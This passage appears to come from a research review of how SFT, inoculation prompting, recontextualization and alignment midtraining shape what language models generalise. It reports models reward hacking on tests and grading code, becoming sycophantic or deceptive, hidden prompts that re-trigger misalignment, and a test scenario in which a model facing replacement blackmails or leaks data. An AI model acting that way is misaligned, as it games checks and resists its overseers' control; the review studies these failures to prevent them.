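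De la Fuente and Conmy also trained Qwen3.5-4B on 2,500 pieces of advice about animals. GPT-4.1 wrote the responses, then produced versions with the same recommendations but without the moral reasons. In one example, the recommendation in every version is to move a harmless spider outdoors. The reason in one version is that the spider may have experiences that matter morally, while the reason in another is that moving it avoids mess. Models trained on the moral reasons expressed more concern for animals on new questions. However, the judge scored expressed concern, so a model could earn a higher score by adding moral reasons to the same recommendation. The result shows that the reasons carry over to new questions, but not that they change what the model recommends.

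The student model showed the trait more strongly when GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons than when the student wrote them itself. But its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, also fell further, from about 73% to between 57% and 60%, compared with 67% to 69% when it wrote its own reasons. More persuasive reasons can therefore come with a loss of ability unrelated to their content.

### Explanations that pick out one feature

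An older experiment with game-playing agents held the actions and rewards fixed more strictly. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021), an agent moved around a room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. In training, the correct object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so each feature predicted the reward perfectly, much like the cow's shape and the grass in the two-feature example.

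The researchers trained some agents to predict a short explanation of each choice as an additional output. The explanations were true but mentioned only one feature, such as shape. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature. Agents trained with explanations chose by the feature in their explanations more than 85% of the time.

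The explanations did not affect which object earned the reward, so they must have changed what the network learned to represent. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) later found the same effect in agents that learned from recorded behaviour instead of acting for themselves, which is closer to SFT.

Adding explanations to training data can help language models, though it does not always. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from conflicting evidence, or to refuse when the evidence did not support an answer. When reasoning traces were added to the training answers, the share of refusals that were justified rose by 18.6 percentage points in Llama and 19.6 points in Qwen. The datasets with traces had only 3% to 6% more examples, so the traces probably account for most of the gain.

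But in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026), training a model on explanations as well as labels lowered its score at recognising harmful combinations of pictures and text from 88.4 to 78.4. In one explanation, the model correctly identified a picture of a printer and the phrase "look like a million bucks", but took them to be about financial empowerment and missed the hint at counterfeiting. It had learned to write plausible explanations without learning to reach the right conclusion. Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem in medical reasoning, although there the final answers improved.

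### The written reasoning and the computation behind it

These results have two possible explanations that are easy to confuse. Training may make certain written reasoning more likely, which leads the model to act in line with it. Or training may strengthen the internal computation that produced the action, whether or not the model writes out any reasoning.

The loss on a response makes the first explanation precise. For a prompt x, a trace t and an action a,

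−log P(t, a | x) = −log P(t | x) − log P(a | x, t).

The first term on the right rewards the model for writing such a trace, and the second rewards it for taking the action after that trace. If the trace considers cheating, training can lower the first term only by making the model more likely to consider cheating. An honest final action affects the second term and does not cancel out that increase.

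De la Fuente and Conmy tested the first term on its own. They removed the boxed answers from the loss, so the model trained on the solution and the sentence about boxes, but not directly on producing the box. It still boxed 97.4% of its answers outside maths. Inserting the sentence at the start of a response, without any training, also made boxes more likely. The written reasoning therefore explains most of the effect in this case.

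Written reasoning can affect other actions as well. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) chose items that three models included in more than 99% of their responses, then inserted hints into the models' reasoning traces. With the hints, two Qwen models included the item in less than 15% of responses, and DeepSeek-R1 included it in 26% to 44%, depending on the hint.

But a trace is not a full record of how a model reaches its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity of nine models to estimate when each had settled on an answer. The estimate matched the point at which the answer appeared in the trace on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the model had already settled on its answer but kept writing as if it were still deciding. Training on such passages can teach a model to write them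 without strengthening the process that produced the answer.

Even when a model relies on a particular computation, SFT doesn't necessarily strengthen it. Gradient descent changes the weights in whatever way most easily makes the training text more likely. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote the text using an instruction that was missing during training. The student therefore had to produce the same text in another way, and may have done so by behaving as though the instruction were always there.

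Lampinen and colleagues' experiment provides the best evidence that explanations can affect an agent's choices without the agent having to read them before acting. The explanations must therefore have affected those choices through representations that the agents also used to choose. Nobody has shown this as clearly for language models that learn ethical reasons.

Learning to write ethical reasoning also doesn't guarantee ethical action. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used RL to reward models for harmful answers, including models trained to have a particular character. After 120 steps, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers followed an argument that a rule did not apply, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b, which had no character training. Before about 86% of their seriously harmful answers, the character-trained models called the request harmful or asked whether they should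 answer it. They still reasoned about ethics, but used that reasoning to justify the answers that earned a reward.

### Hidden transfer and the missing comparison

The deleted instruction could also have affected the students through subliminal learning, as the animal prompts did. Azarbal and colleagues' teacher and main student were both GPT-4o-mini, so the teacher's honest code could contain hidden traces of the instruction to pass the tests. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini students, as we would expect from subliminal learning.

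The other OpenAI models also special-cased more when the instruction was missing, so the researchers concluded that hidden transfer can't be the whole explanation. Readable mentions of the tests could have influenced any of the models. Still, traits sometimes pass between models with different weights, so the comparison does not rule out some hidden transfer to those models.

A more direct test would be to train on the code without the traces. If special-casing no longer rose, the traces would be responsible. If it still rose in GPT-4o-mini but not in the other models, hidden transfer would be the likely cause. The researchers agreed that this comparison would be valuable but did not report it. They could also have rewritten the traces to leave out the tests.

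Dubiński and colleagues made a similar comparison in their work on conditional misalignment. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on responses that Qwen3-32B had written after reasoning, once with the reasoning traces and once without. Training without the traces still reduced misalignment compared with an earlier baseline. A response written after reasoning can therefore keep some of the benefit of that reasoning even when the trace is removed.

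Kutasov and colleagues' results raise the same question, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the responses for its own further training. Some of the deleted instruction's effect could have passed to the student without any reader noticing. Two results suggest that this isn't the full explanation. The advice that Claude wrote under such an instruction had little effect until Claude rewrote it, although Claude also had the constitution in its prompt when rewriting. And in De la Fuente and Conmy's experiments, reasons written by GPT-4.1 influenced a Qwen model, even though hidden transfer between different models should be weak.

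A test similar to the one for code would train a model on the honeypot responses that reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, with their explanations deleted and their actions unchanged. If the misbehaviour rate were then around 15%, the explanations would account for most of the benefit.

Other work confirms that removing bad actions from a dataset can leave much of their influence behind. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes training the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with responses from different models. Flash learned to blackmail in a test scenario when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Olmo 3's original training data. About 540 of the prompts had led to role-play. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with the Olmo responses removed the blackmail, but dropping the prompts had almost no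 effect.

The remaining responses evidently contained enough of Gemini's habits to produce the behaviour. Because the teacher and student had different starting weights, the researchers doubt that subliminal learning in its usual sense was responsible. Rosser and Lee report in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that filtering also did little to remove milder habits, such as using bold text. This may be why Kutasov and colleagues gained little by deleting bad actions but a lot by replacing the responses.

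### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

Researchers had compared the value of right answers and right reasoning before, mostly in mathematics. *Outcome supervision* gives a solution one score for its result, while *process supervision* scores each step. Step scores show where a solution went wrong. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that they can also penalise a wrong step in a solution that still reaches the correct answer.

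In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared outcome feedback, which judges only the final answer, with feedback on the reasoning steps. Outcome feedback was enough to get accurate final answers and needed fewer human labels. Feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, helped reduce errors in the reasoning. They recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete check exists. Azarbal and colleagues' check on the code was reliable but incomplete, because it ignored the traces that the model also learned to write.

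Hunter Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained reward models, which score solutions, on the same solutions labelled in three ways: a large model judged each step, the same model judged each solution as a whole, or a program checked the final answer. Step labels worked best at every dataset size, and the model's whole-solution labels worked better than the program's. Part of the advantage of step labels over the program's labels therefore comes from rejecting solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues warn that their maths dataset may exaggerate this problem.

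*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that process supervision gave an overall gain of about 8%, and that collecting human judgements of every step took a great deal of labour. The reward models in this comparison judged candidate solutions, so the result does not show how a model trained on those judgements would behave on unfamiliar tasks.

When developers use step scores as rewards in RL, models can learn to exploit them. *VeriGate* (2026) argues that step reward models are risky as the main source of reward because they learn from imperfect data. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models that raise their scores by adding many correct but unnecessary steps, or by writing very few, without getting more answers right.

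Recent methods often combine both kinds of feedback. In *LongTraceRL* (2026), a model that reasons over long texts earns

reward = (1 − α) × score for the answer + α × score for the reasoning,

where α sets the weight of the reasoning. If wrong answers can earn the second part, a model can raise its reward without solving the question. In the experiment, it drifted towards listing items from the text that looked like part of the answer. Giving the reasoning reward only to correct answers raised the average test score from 57.1 to 59.0.

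The study of harmful pictures and text in which imitating explanations lowered the score also tested a reward for good reasoning. Adding this reward to RL on the final label raised the score from 55.0 to 77.0 on one dataset and from 61.5 to 67.7 on another, but by 1.1 points or less on the other two. A developer who wants a model to act for good reasons may therefore get different results by rewarding it for producing such reasons than by showing them to it.

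## The same examples under different instructions or after different earlier training

Azarbal and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-4o-mini on identical honest code. The copies learned different things because only one was trained with the instruction to pass the tests. Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same examples during fine-tuning.

### Insecure code requested for a class

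Betley and colleagues also built a control version of their insecure-code dataset, with the same code but with users who asked for flawed code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a course on secure programming. Any check on the code alone would give the two datasets the same score, but models trained on the control did not become broadly misaligned on the original tests.

Betley and colleagues suggested that the request explains the flaws, since an assistant that does what users ask would write insecure code when asked for it. Without the request, the same answers fit an assistant with malicious intentions. Daniel Tan and colleagues report in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained on the control still learned the narrow behaviour, writing insecure code about as often as models trained on the original dataset.

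How well these models behave depends partly on how a question is worded. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the control dataset with seven random seeds, and the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. They then put each question in a message from a user preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. Misaligned answers rose to 7.1%, although the user also stated that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. When asked about gender roles this way, one model replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%, so the effect may not appear in every model.

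### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

In 2025, two teams published a more general version of this idea, which both called inoculation prompting. It is meant for datasets that teach something useful together with something unwanted. As in the experiment with owls, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that names the unwanted trait, and leave the instruction out after training. They don't change the responses in the dataset.

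Tan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on maths solutions written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. One copy, trained without an inoculation instruction, learned both traits. Another was trained with such an instruction, a system prompt saying that it always responds in Spanish. When the researchers replaced that prompt after training with a request to be concise, this copy answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, although no training example contained any. With only a standard system prompt, it did so 35% of the time. When the training instruction mentioned capitals instead of Spanish, the model learned to answer in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

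The instruction works somewhat like a feature that the model has already learned. A model told to write in Spanish already gives Spanish words a high probability, so they cause little error and training does little to change the model's usual language. The capital letters still cause errors, so the model learns to write in capitals.

Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment. They put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example in three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unusual tastes in art and music. The last dataset contained nothing harmful (in one example, the assistant said it liked out-of-tune recorder solos), but ordinary training on it also caused some misalignment. Models trained with the added sentence gave far fewer misaligned answers in all three cases. They still wrote insecure code, cheated on easy checks and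 expressed odd tastes, perhaps because the sentence described general malice and not these specific behaviors.

The effect of an instruction depends on its content. Saying that the model's code often has subtle errors prevented most of the misalignment from training on insecure code, but a nearly identical instruction that mentioned writing code and left out the errors did not prevent it.

### A simple model of inoculation

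The other team, Nevan Wichers and colleagues, offer a rough mathematical model in their own *Inoculation Prompting*. It measures how strongly a model shows some trait:

- a is the level before training, with an ordinary prompt.
- b is the level before training, with the added instruction.
- t is the level in the training examples.

Suppose training succeeds completely, so that the model shows the trait at level t when the instruction is present. The change under the instruction is then t − b. If a fraction k of that change carries over to ordinary prompts, the level with an ordinary prompt after training is

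a + k(t − b).

If the instruction has no effect, b equals a, and when k is 1 the trait rises to t, as in ordinary training. If the instruction already raises the trait to t, the model has nothing left to learn, and the trait stays at a with an ordinary prompt. The table gives an example with invented numbers and k = 1.

| Trait | Before training, ordinary prompt | Before training, with instruction | Training examples | After training, ordinary prompt |
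|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 5% | 80% | 90% | 15% |
| Wanted, unaffected by the instruction | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Wanted, but raised by the instruction | 20% | 70% | 90% | 40% |

The last row shows how inoculation can prevent useful learning. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses with two traits at once. When the responses were playful and brief, an instruction to be brief prevented most of the brevity and preserved nearly all the playfulness. When they were empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful also stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful responses tend to be more empathetic. Across 32 combinations of traits, instructions and datasets, k was usually close to 1 and somewhat lower for large changes.

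*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the same idea for single responses. Let q(y) be the probability of a response y under the training signal, π₀(y) the original model's probability of writing it after an ordinary prompt, and πₛ(y) that probability with the added instruction. Then

log(q(y)/πₛ(y)) = log(q(y)/π₀(y)) − log(πₛ(y)/π₀(y)).

The left side measures how much more likely training still has to make the response. The instruction reduces this most for responses that it makes much more likely by itself. The equation does not determine k, which measures how far the remaining changes carry over to ordinary prompts.

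### Results in four settings

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on small models that were learning a useful skill and a bad habit from the same examples. In one setting, every program in the training data passed the visible test by returning the listed answer. With two of the four inoculation instructions, the base model Qwen-2-7B solved more problems correctly after training than before, although it had seen only cheating solutions. The model could still use those solutions to learn Python syntax and how to follow a request.

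In another setting, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high scores in training and low ones in the test. Telling the model about this pattern during training prevented most of the loss in accuracy. Instructions that named an unrelated category, such as shoe size, helped much less, so changing the prompt between training and testing was not enough by itself. In the other two settings, sycophantic answers to maths questions and rude but persuasive replies on Reddit, the method reduced the unwanted trait, but not with every instruction.

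The simple model predicts that instructions with a stronger effect before training should protect better. This was broadly true in four of five comparisons, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90, so a developer can use little compute to compare instructions before training. The exception was Qwen-2-7B. None of the instructions made it cheat before training, so the simple model predicts no benefit, yet some of them worked well. Qwen-2-7B had no earlier training in following instructions, so the instructions may have started to have an effect only as it learned to follow them.

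Small differences in how an instruction is worded can also matter. In the maths setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions to praise the user led to less praise after training, but the model still agreed with wrong answers. Preliminary experiments suggested that protection weakens over longer training, and two of six models became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

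### Traits that return under other prompts

Inoculation makes a model less likely to show a trait by default, but the model may still have learned it. Tan and colleagues found that models inoculated against emergent misalignment still gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are evil". The prompt "You write secure code" had the same effect, which is harder to explain because it describes the opposite of the training data.

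Dubiński and colleagues found more such triggers in GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" sentence. The models gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described them as truth-seeking or told them not to worry about offending people. The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in models trained on secure code.

In another experiment, researchers trained models on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 that gave personal details matching Adolf Hitler's biography. The 90 examples also asked for an unusual answer format. When a question used this format, models trained without inoculation said their name was Hitler 31% of the time. When the researchers added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, nine of ten models almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did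 when the instruction was present. Some also did so in response to "When roleplaying, be funny!" or an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. The rate under the "be funny" prompt varied from 0% to 90% between random seeds. With a different inoculation instruction, which mentioned well-known people of the twentieth century, only prompts very similar to that instruction triggered the behavior.

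These triggers are partly predictable. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts that bring back more of the suppressed behaviour produce internal activity more similar to what the inoculation instruction produces. Two prompts with opposite meanings can produce similar activity, perhaps because they share words and structure.

Which model wrote the training responses also affects later behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for them. The prompt later caused misalignment in 11.6% of responses to general questions when GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself under that prompt, compared with 21.6% when Qwen3-32B had written them. With the self-written answers, similar and opposite prompts no longer caused any misalignment. A model's own answers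 contain less that is new to it, so training has less to change. But in a related experiment, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not help in the same way. Including reasoning traces in the training data also weakened the triggers without removing them.

### Newer forms of inoculation

One way to reduce unwanted triggers is to show the model good behaviour under ordinary prompts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) assume that developers can identify a small set of clean examples, which have the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They repeated clean examples that made up 5% of the dataset until these filled 25% of training, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. The remaining examples kept the inoculation instruction.

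In all six of their settings, this method reduced the unwanted trait under prompts that did not ask for it. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait than with standard inoculation. To test whether repetition alone explained the improvement, the researchers repeated the same clean examples equally often but put the inoculation instruction before each one. This also improved on standard inoculation, but by less. The clean examples show the model what to do when the instruction is absent. Bad examples included among them by mistake increased the unwanted trait considerably, whereas clean examples left among the inoculated ones had little effect.

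Another approach replaces the instruction with a temporary change to the model. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait alone. They keep it attached but frozen while a second adapter learns from the mixed data, then discard the first. This works even when no prompt can produce the trait. In one setting, the training responses were in French but encoded with a cipher that the original model could not use. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With the adapters, the model learned to answer in French without reliably acquiring the cipher, although this training contained no unencoded French.

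The simplest version of these adapters also left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting. But it preserved less of the wanted trait, and the versions that preserved more also left more triggers. Averaged over nine settings, the differences between methods were too uncertain to rank them firmly.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the English instruction with a new token that developers remove before releasing the model, so users can't type it. The method worked for reward hacking but not for sycophancy or harassment. Their analysis suggests that it hides the harmful behaviour behind inputs that users can't enter rather than deleting it, so other inputs may still trigger such behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a similar token at an earlier stage of training, and every related prompt tested increased misalignment,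 though none contained the token.

### Writing under one instruction and training under another

In RL, an instruction that asks for cheating can lead the model to cheat more during training. In 2025, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues proposed a related method, recontextualization, that avoids this problem. The model writes its responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. The training step then treats those responses as if they answered a prompt that permits misbehaviour.

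Recontextualization reverses the order of the prompts in the honest-code experiment. A good response becomes an example of behaving well even when the prompt allows misbehaviour, while a bad one becomes an example of doing what the prompt permitted. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that the method reduced four kinds of misbehaviour, including writing special cases to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the code that grades a solution, and sycophancy.

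The difference between the two prompts seems to matter. In one of the team's experiments, using the same prompt for writing and training increased cheating, whether the prompt encouraged cheating, discouraged it or did neither. But the writing prompt also changes what the model writes, so these results isolate the effect of the training instruction less cleanly than the control with insecure code does.

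Recontextualization can also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. In an experiment on deception, the training prompts told the model to lie, but only a quarter of its initial responses were deceptive. The model then followed unrelated instructions less well than after ordinary training, possibly because it had learned that its responses need not match its instructions. The method also helps less when the reward is accurate. With a lie detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary RL reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization reduced it to 6.0%.

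### The same data after different earlier training

An instruction used in fine-tuning can keep a trait from spreading to other prompts only if the model has learned to connect the two in earlier training. Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on more German answers, all with the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish with the Bob prompt. When they skipped the first stage, the same fine-tuning made the model answer in German with the Bob prompt too. The difference therefore came from what the model had already learned about Alice. The Alice prompt worked less well in a similar experiment with capital letters, so a learned association does not always give strong protection.

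Earlier training can also teach a model why an assistant behaves in a certain way. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about a Model Spec, which is a developer's description of how its model should behave. They did this in midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning, and then fine-tuned the model on conversations that followed the spec.

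In their simplest experiment, the fine-tuning conversations showed an assistant that preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American culture, or no general value at all. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

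The affordability copy then preferred cheaper options in subjects such as art, transport and fashion, and the pro-America copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both copies had the same fine-tuning data, so the documents determined which explanation each one applied to new subjects.

To test whether the documents alone could have taught the values, Li and colleagues trained copies of the model on the documents and general instruction-following data, but not on the cheese conversations. These copies showed the values less strongly than copies also trained on the cheese conversations. The conversations therefore strengthened the values, even though they never mentioned prices or politics in general.

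### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues then used the method on a safety problem. They had a model act as a company's email agent. In the scenario, the agent discovers that the company may replace it and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The model had been fine-tuned only on short conversations in which it followed the spec, so the test involved unfamiliar tools, longer texts and a threat to the model itself. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

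They compared the method with fine-tuning on conversations that included reasoning traces, which is part of an existing approach called deliberative alignment. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning traces | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

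The documents made a large difference in Qwen2.5-32B. In Qwen3-32B, conversations with reasoning produced most of the improvement without them. In both models, training on the documents and then on conversations without reasoning worked better than training only on conversations with reasoning. A developer could therefore teach aligned reasoning without training directly on reasoning traces, which might help keep those traces useful for monitoring.

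The advantage shrank as the amount of fine-tuning data grew. Li and colleagues kept the spec documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B reached similar results with about 40 times fewer conversations. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations contained no reasoning and about 10 times fewer when they did. These figures don't count the spec documents, so they don't measure the reduction in total training. With the largest sets of conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B misbehaved almost as rarely without midtraining as with it. Both rates were close to zero, so the test could not show whether the documents still helped. Each data point also came from a single training run.

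### Rules and explained values

Developers disagree on whether a spec should rely on clear rules or explain the values behind them. Unexplained rules may not cover a new situation, and general values may be too vague to determine what to do in it. Li and colleagues compared three specs that shared the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided the rules into many detailed sub-rules. The two longer specs were equally long, and all three produced the same amount of training data.

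Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour. The difference between them was clearer in the models' reasoning. Li and colleagues searched that reasoning for cases where a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with detailed sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explained values | 2% | 0% |

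Explaining the values worked better on this measure, especially in Qwen2.5-32B. More detailed rules also helped, and the comparison covered only one set of rules and one family of models. No spec gave values without rules, so the result supports explaining rules more than it supports leaving them out.

### When the effect of midtraining fades

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published two months before Li and colleagues' results, describes a less successful attempt. Researchers started with an ordinary pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems faced a choice and took the aligned action. They trained a second copy on documents in which AI systems took the misaligned action, and a third on neither set. All three copies then went through SFT and RL for reasoning on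 maths, code and question answering, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on aligned documents did best and the copy trained on misaligned ones did worst, as expected. The difference was smaller on questions from a textbook on AI safety. On most tests based on conversations, these two copies behaved about equally well, and both did as well as or better than the copy trained on neither set. On one benchmark, the misaligned documents led to better behaviour than the aligned ones. The researchers suggest that both sets of documents may make alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI systems in them behave. The three copies had similar average scores on tests in which they acted as agents.

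A team at Google DeepMind had more success when it adapted Li and colleagues' method for Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote documents describing a world in which Gemini had certain good traits, and conversations in which the assistant showed those traits. It then tested the resulting models in unfamiliar situations. In one, the model played a therapist while another model, playing the client, tried to get it to confirm delusions. Fine-tuning on the conversations improved behaviour on all four safety tests, by varying amounts. Midtraining on the documents improved behaviour on most of the tests, and often added to the benefit of fine-tuning.

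The team spent many weeks on midtraining without good results, and its models often lost other abilities. Starting from a model without chat training seemed to help, though the researchers did not test this separately. Early versions could list the desired traits when asked about important values, but did not reliably show them in conversation. Midtraining taught this kind of knowledge much better than fine-tuning on conversations did, so testing what a model can state about its values may greatly overestimate midtraining's effect on its behaviour.

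The conversations could also teach a broader rule than the team intended. In one early dataset, every request was unclear and the assistant asked for clarification. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification even when a user wanted to know what 1 + 1 is, because "always ask" fitted the data as well as "ask when the request is unclear". Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data helped with such problems.

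### Whether the midtraining results conflict

The three projects differ in what came after the documents as well as in the documents themselves.

| | Li and colleagues | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of a spec and its reasons | Stories and articles about AI systems making a choice | Posts, emails and papers describing Gemini's traits |
| Later training | Conversations that follow the spec | Reasoning SFT and RL without safety training | Conversations that show the traits, with ordinary SFT data |
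| Result on unfamiliar tests | Large improvement | No consistent difference between aligned and misaligned documents | Improvement on most tests |

Li and colleagues claim that documents change what a model learns from later examples of good behaviour. OpenAI's later training was not designed to provide such examples, so its experiment tested whether documents are enough by themselves. Li and colleagues agree with OpenAI's study on this point, as they also found that their documents alone fell far short of the result of both stages together.

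The amount of text is unlikely to explain the difference, because OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as Li and colleagues. The content may matter more. Li and colleagues' documents explained principles that were then illustrated by the fine-tuning conversations, whereas OpenAI's mostly described particular choices and gave reasons against the alternative. OpenAI did see a benefit from the aligned documents in a blackmail scenario, which came from the same earlier study as Li and colleagues' tests. OpenAI's result was therefore closest to Li and colleagues' on the test most like theirs, although one scenario is weak evidence.

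The studies do not show whether the effect of midtraining survives long further training. Li and colleagues did not follow their fine-tuning with large-scale RL, and in OpenAI's experiment further RL affected behaviour on unfamiliar tests more than the choice of documents did. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that even ordinary fine-tuning, on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, removed the advantage from their documents. They suggest that developers may need to take specific steps to preserve values learned from documents. Fine-tuning on matching conversations might be one such step, but none of these studies tested whether the combined effect of documents and conversations lasts through reasoning RL on the scale that OpenAI used.

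## How reinforcement learning selects among strategies that earn the same reward

SFT gives a model text to imitate, and the details of that text can favour one solution over another, whereas RL only scores the model's own behaviour. If two strategies earn the same score on every training task, the reward does not favour either one.

The standard example comes from a 2022 paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right.

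The agent could still get past obstacles, so it had kept its skill but used it for the wrong purpose. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model remains capable on new inputs but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended.

Training on tasks where the two strategies earn different rewards can correct the problem, though not necessarily immediately. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent searched a grid for cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and equally likely to be anywhere in the others. The agent first moved up and left at random. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where possible, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese. In CoinRun, the agent would have earned no extra reward during training by making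 that last change.

### A model of competing strategies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a mixture of fixed strategies. The probability of response y to prompt x is

π(y | x) = w1π1(y | x) + … + wNπN(y | x),

where πi is strategy i and the weight wi is how often the model uses it. Each weight depends on an adjustable number ηi, called a logit:

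wi = e^(ηi) ÷ (e^(η1) + … + e^(ηN)).

Let ri be the average reward that strategy i earns on the training tasks. The model's average reward is then R = Σ wj rj, and gradient ascent raises each logit in proportion to the slope of R. A higher ηi increases wi at the rate wi(1 − wi) and reduces every other weight wj at the rate wi wj. Adding up the effects on reward gives

slope of R with respect to ηi = wi ri − wi Σ wj rj = wi(ri − R).

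A strategy's logit therefore rises when it earns more than the average and falls when it earns less. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every strategy that earns less than the best one eventually disappears. Among strategies that tie for the best reward, the factor wi makes the logit of the more common one rise faster, so its lead grows.

Suppose an untrained CoinRun agent goes right 30% of the time, goes to the coin 10% of the time and wanders about the other 60%. The weights are (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and the rewards are (1, 1, 0), so R = 0.4. The logits change at these rates:

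- go right: 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18
- reach the coin: 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06
- wander: 0.6 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.24

The table follows the same equations further. Time is in the units of these rates.

| Time | Go right | Reach the coin | Wander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 3 | 56% | 12% | 31% |
| 8 | 79% | 10% | 11% |
| 23 | 91% | 6% | 3% |

Reaching the coin becomes slightly more common at first, as wandering declines, and then loses ground even though it always earns the full reward.

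Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the probability of the most common of several tied strategies eventually approaches 1. In this example it does. The three rates always add up to zero, so the sum of the logits never changes. The logit for wandering falls without limit, so the sum of the other two must rise without limit. The proof also shows that e^(−η) for reaching the coin always exceeds e^(−η) for going right by the same amount, so the logit for reaching the coin has an upper limit and the logit for going right must rise without limit.

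The outcome depends on the optimizer as well as the reward. Under natural gradient ascent, which adjusts each step for how much it changes the model's output probabilities, the weights follow the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. Each weight changes at the rate wi(ri − R), so strategies that earn the same reward keep their original ratio. The agent would end up going right 75% of the time and to the coin 25% of the time.

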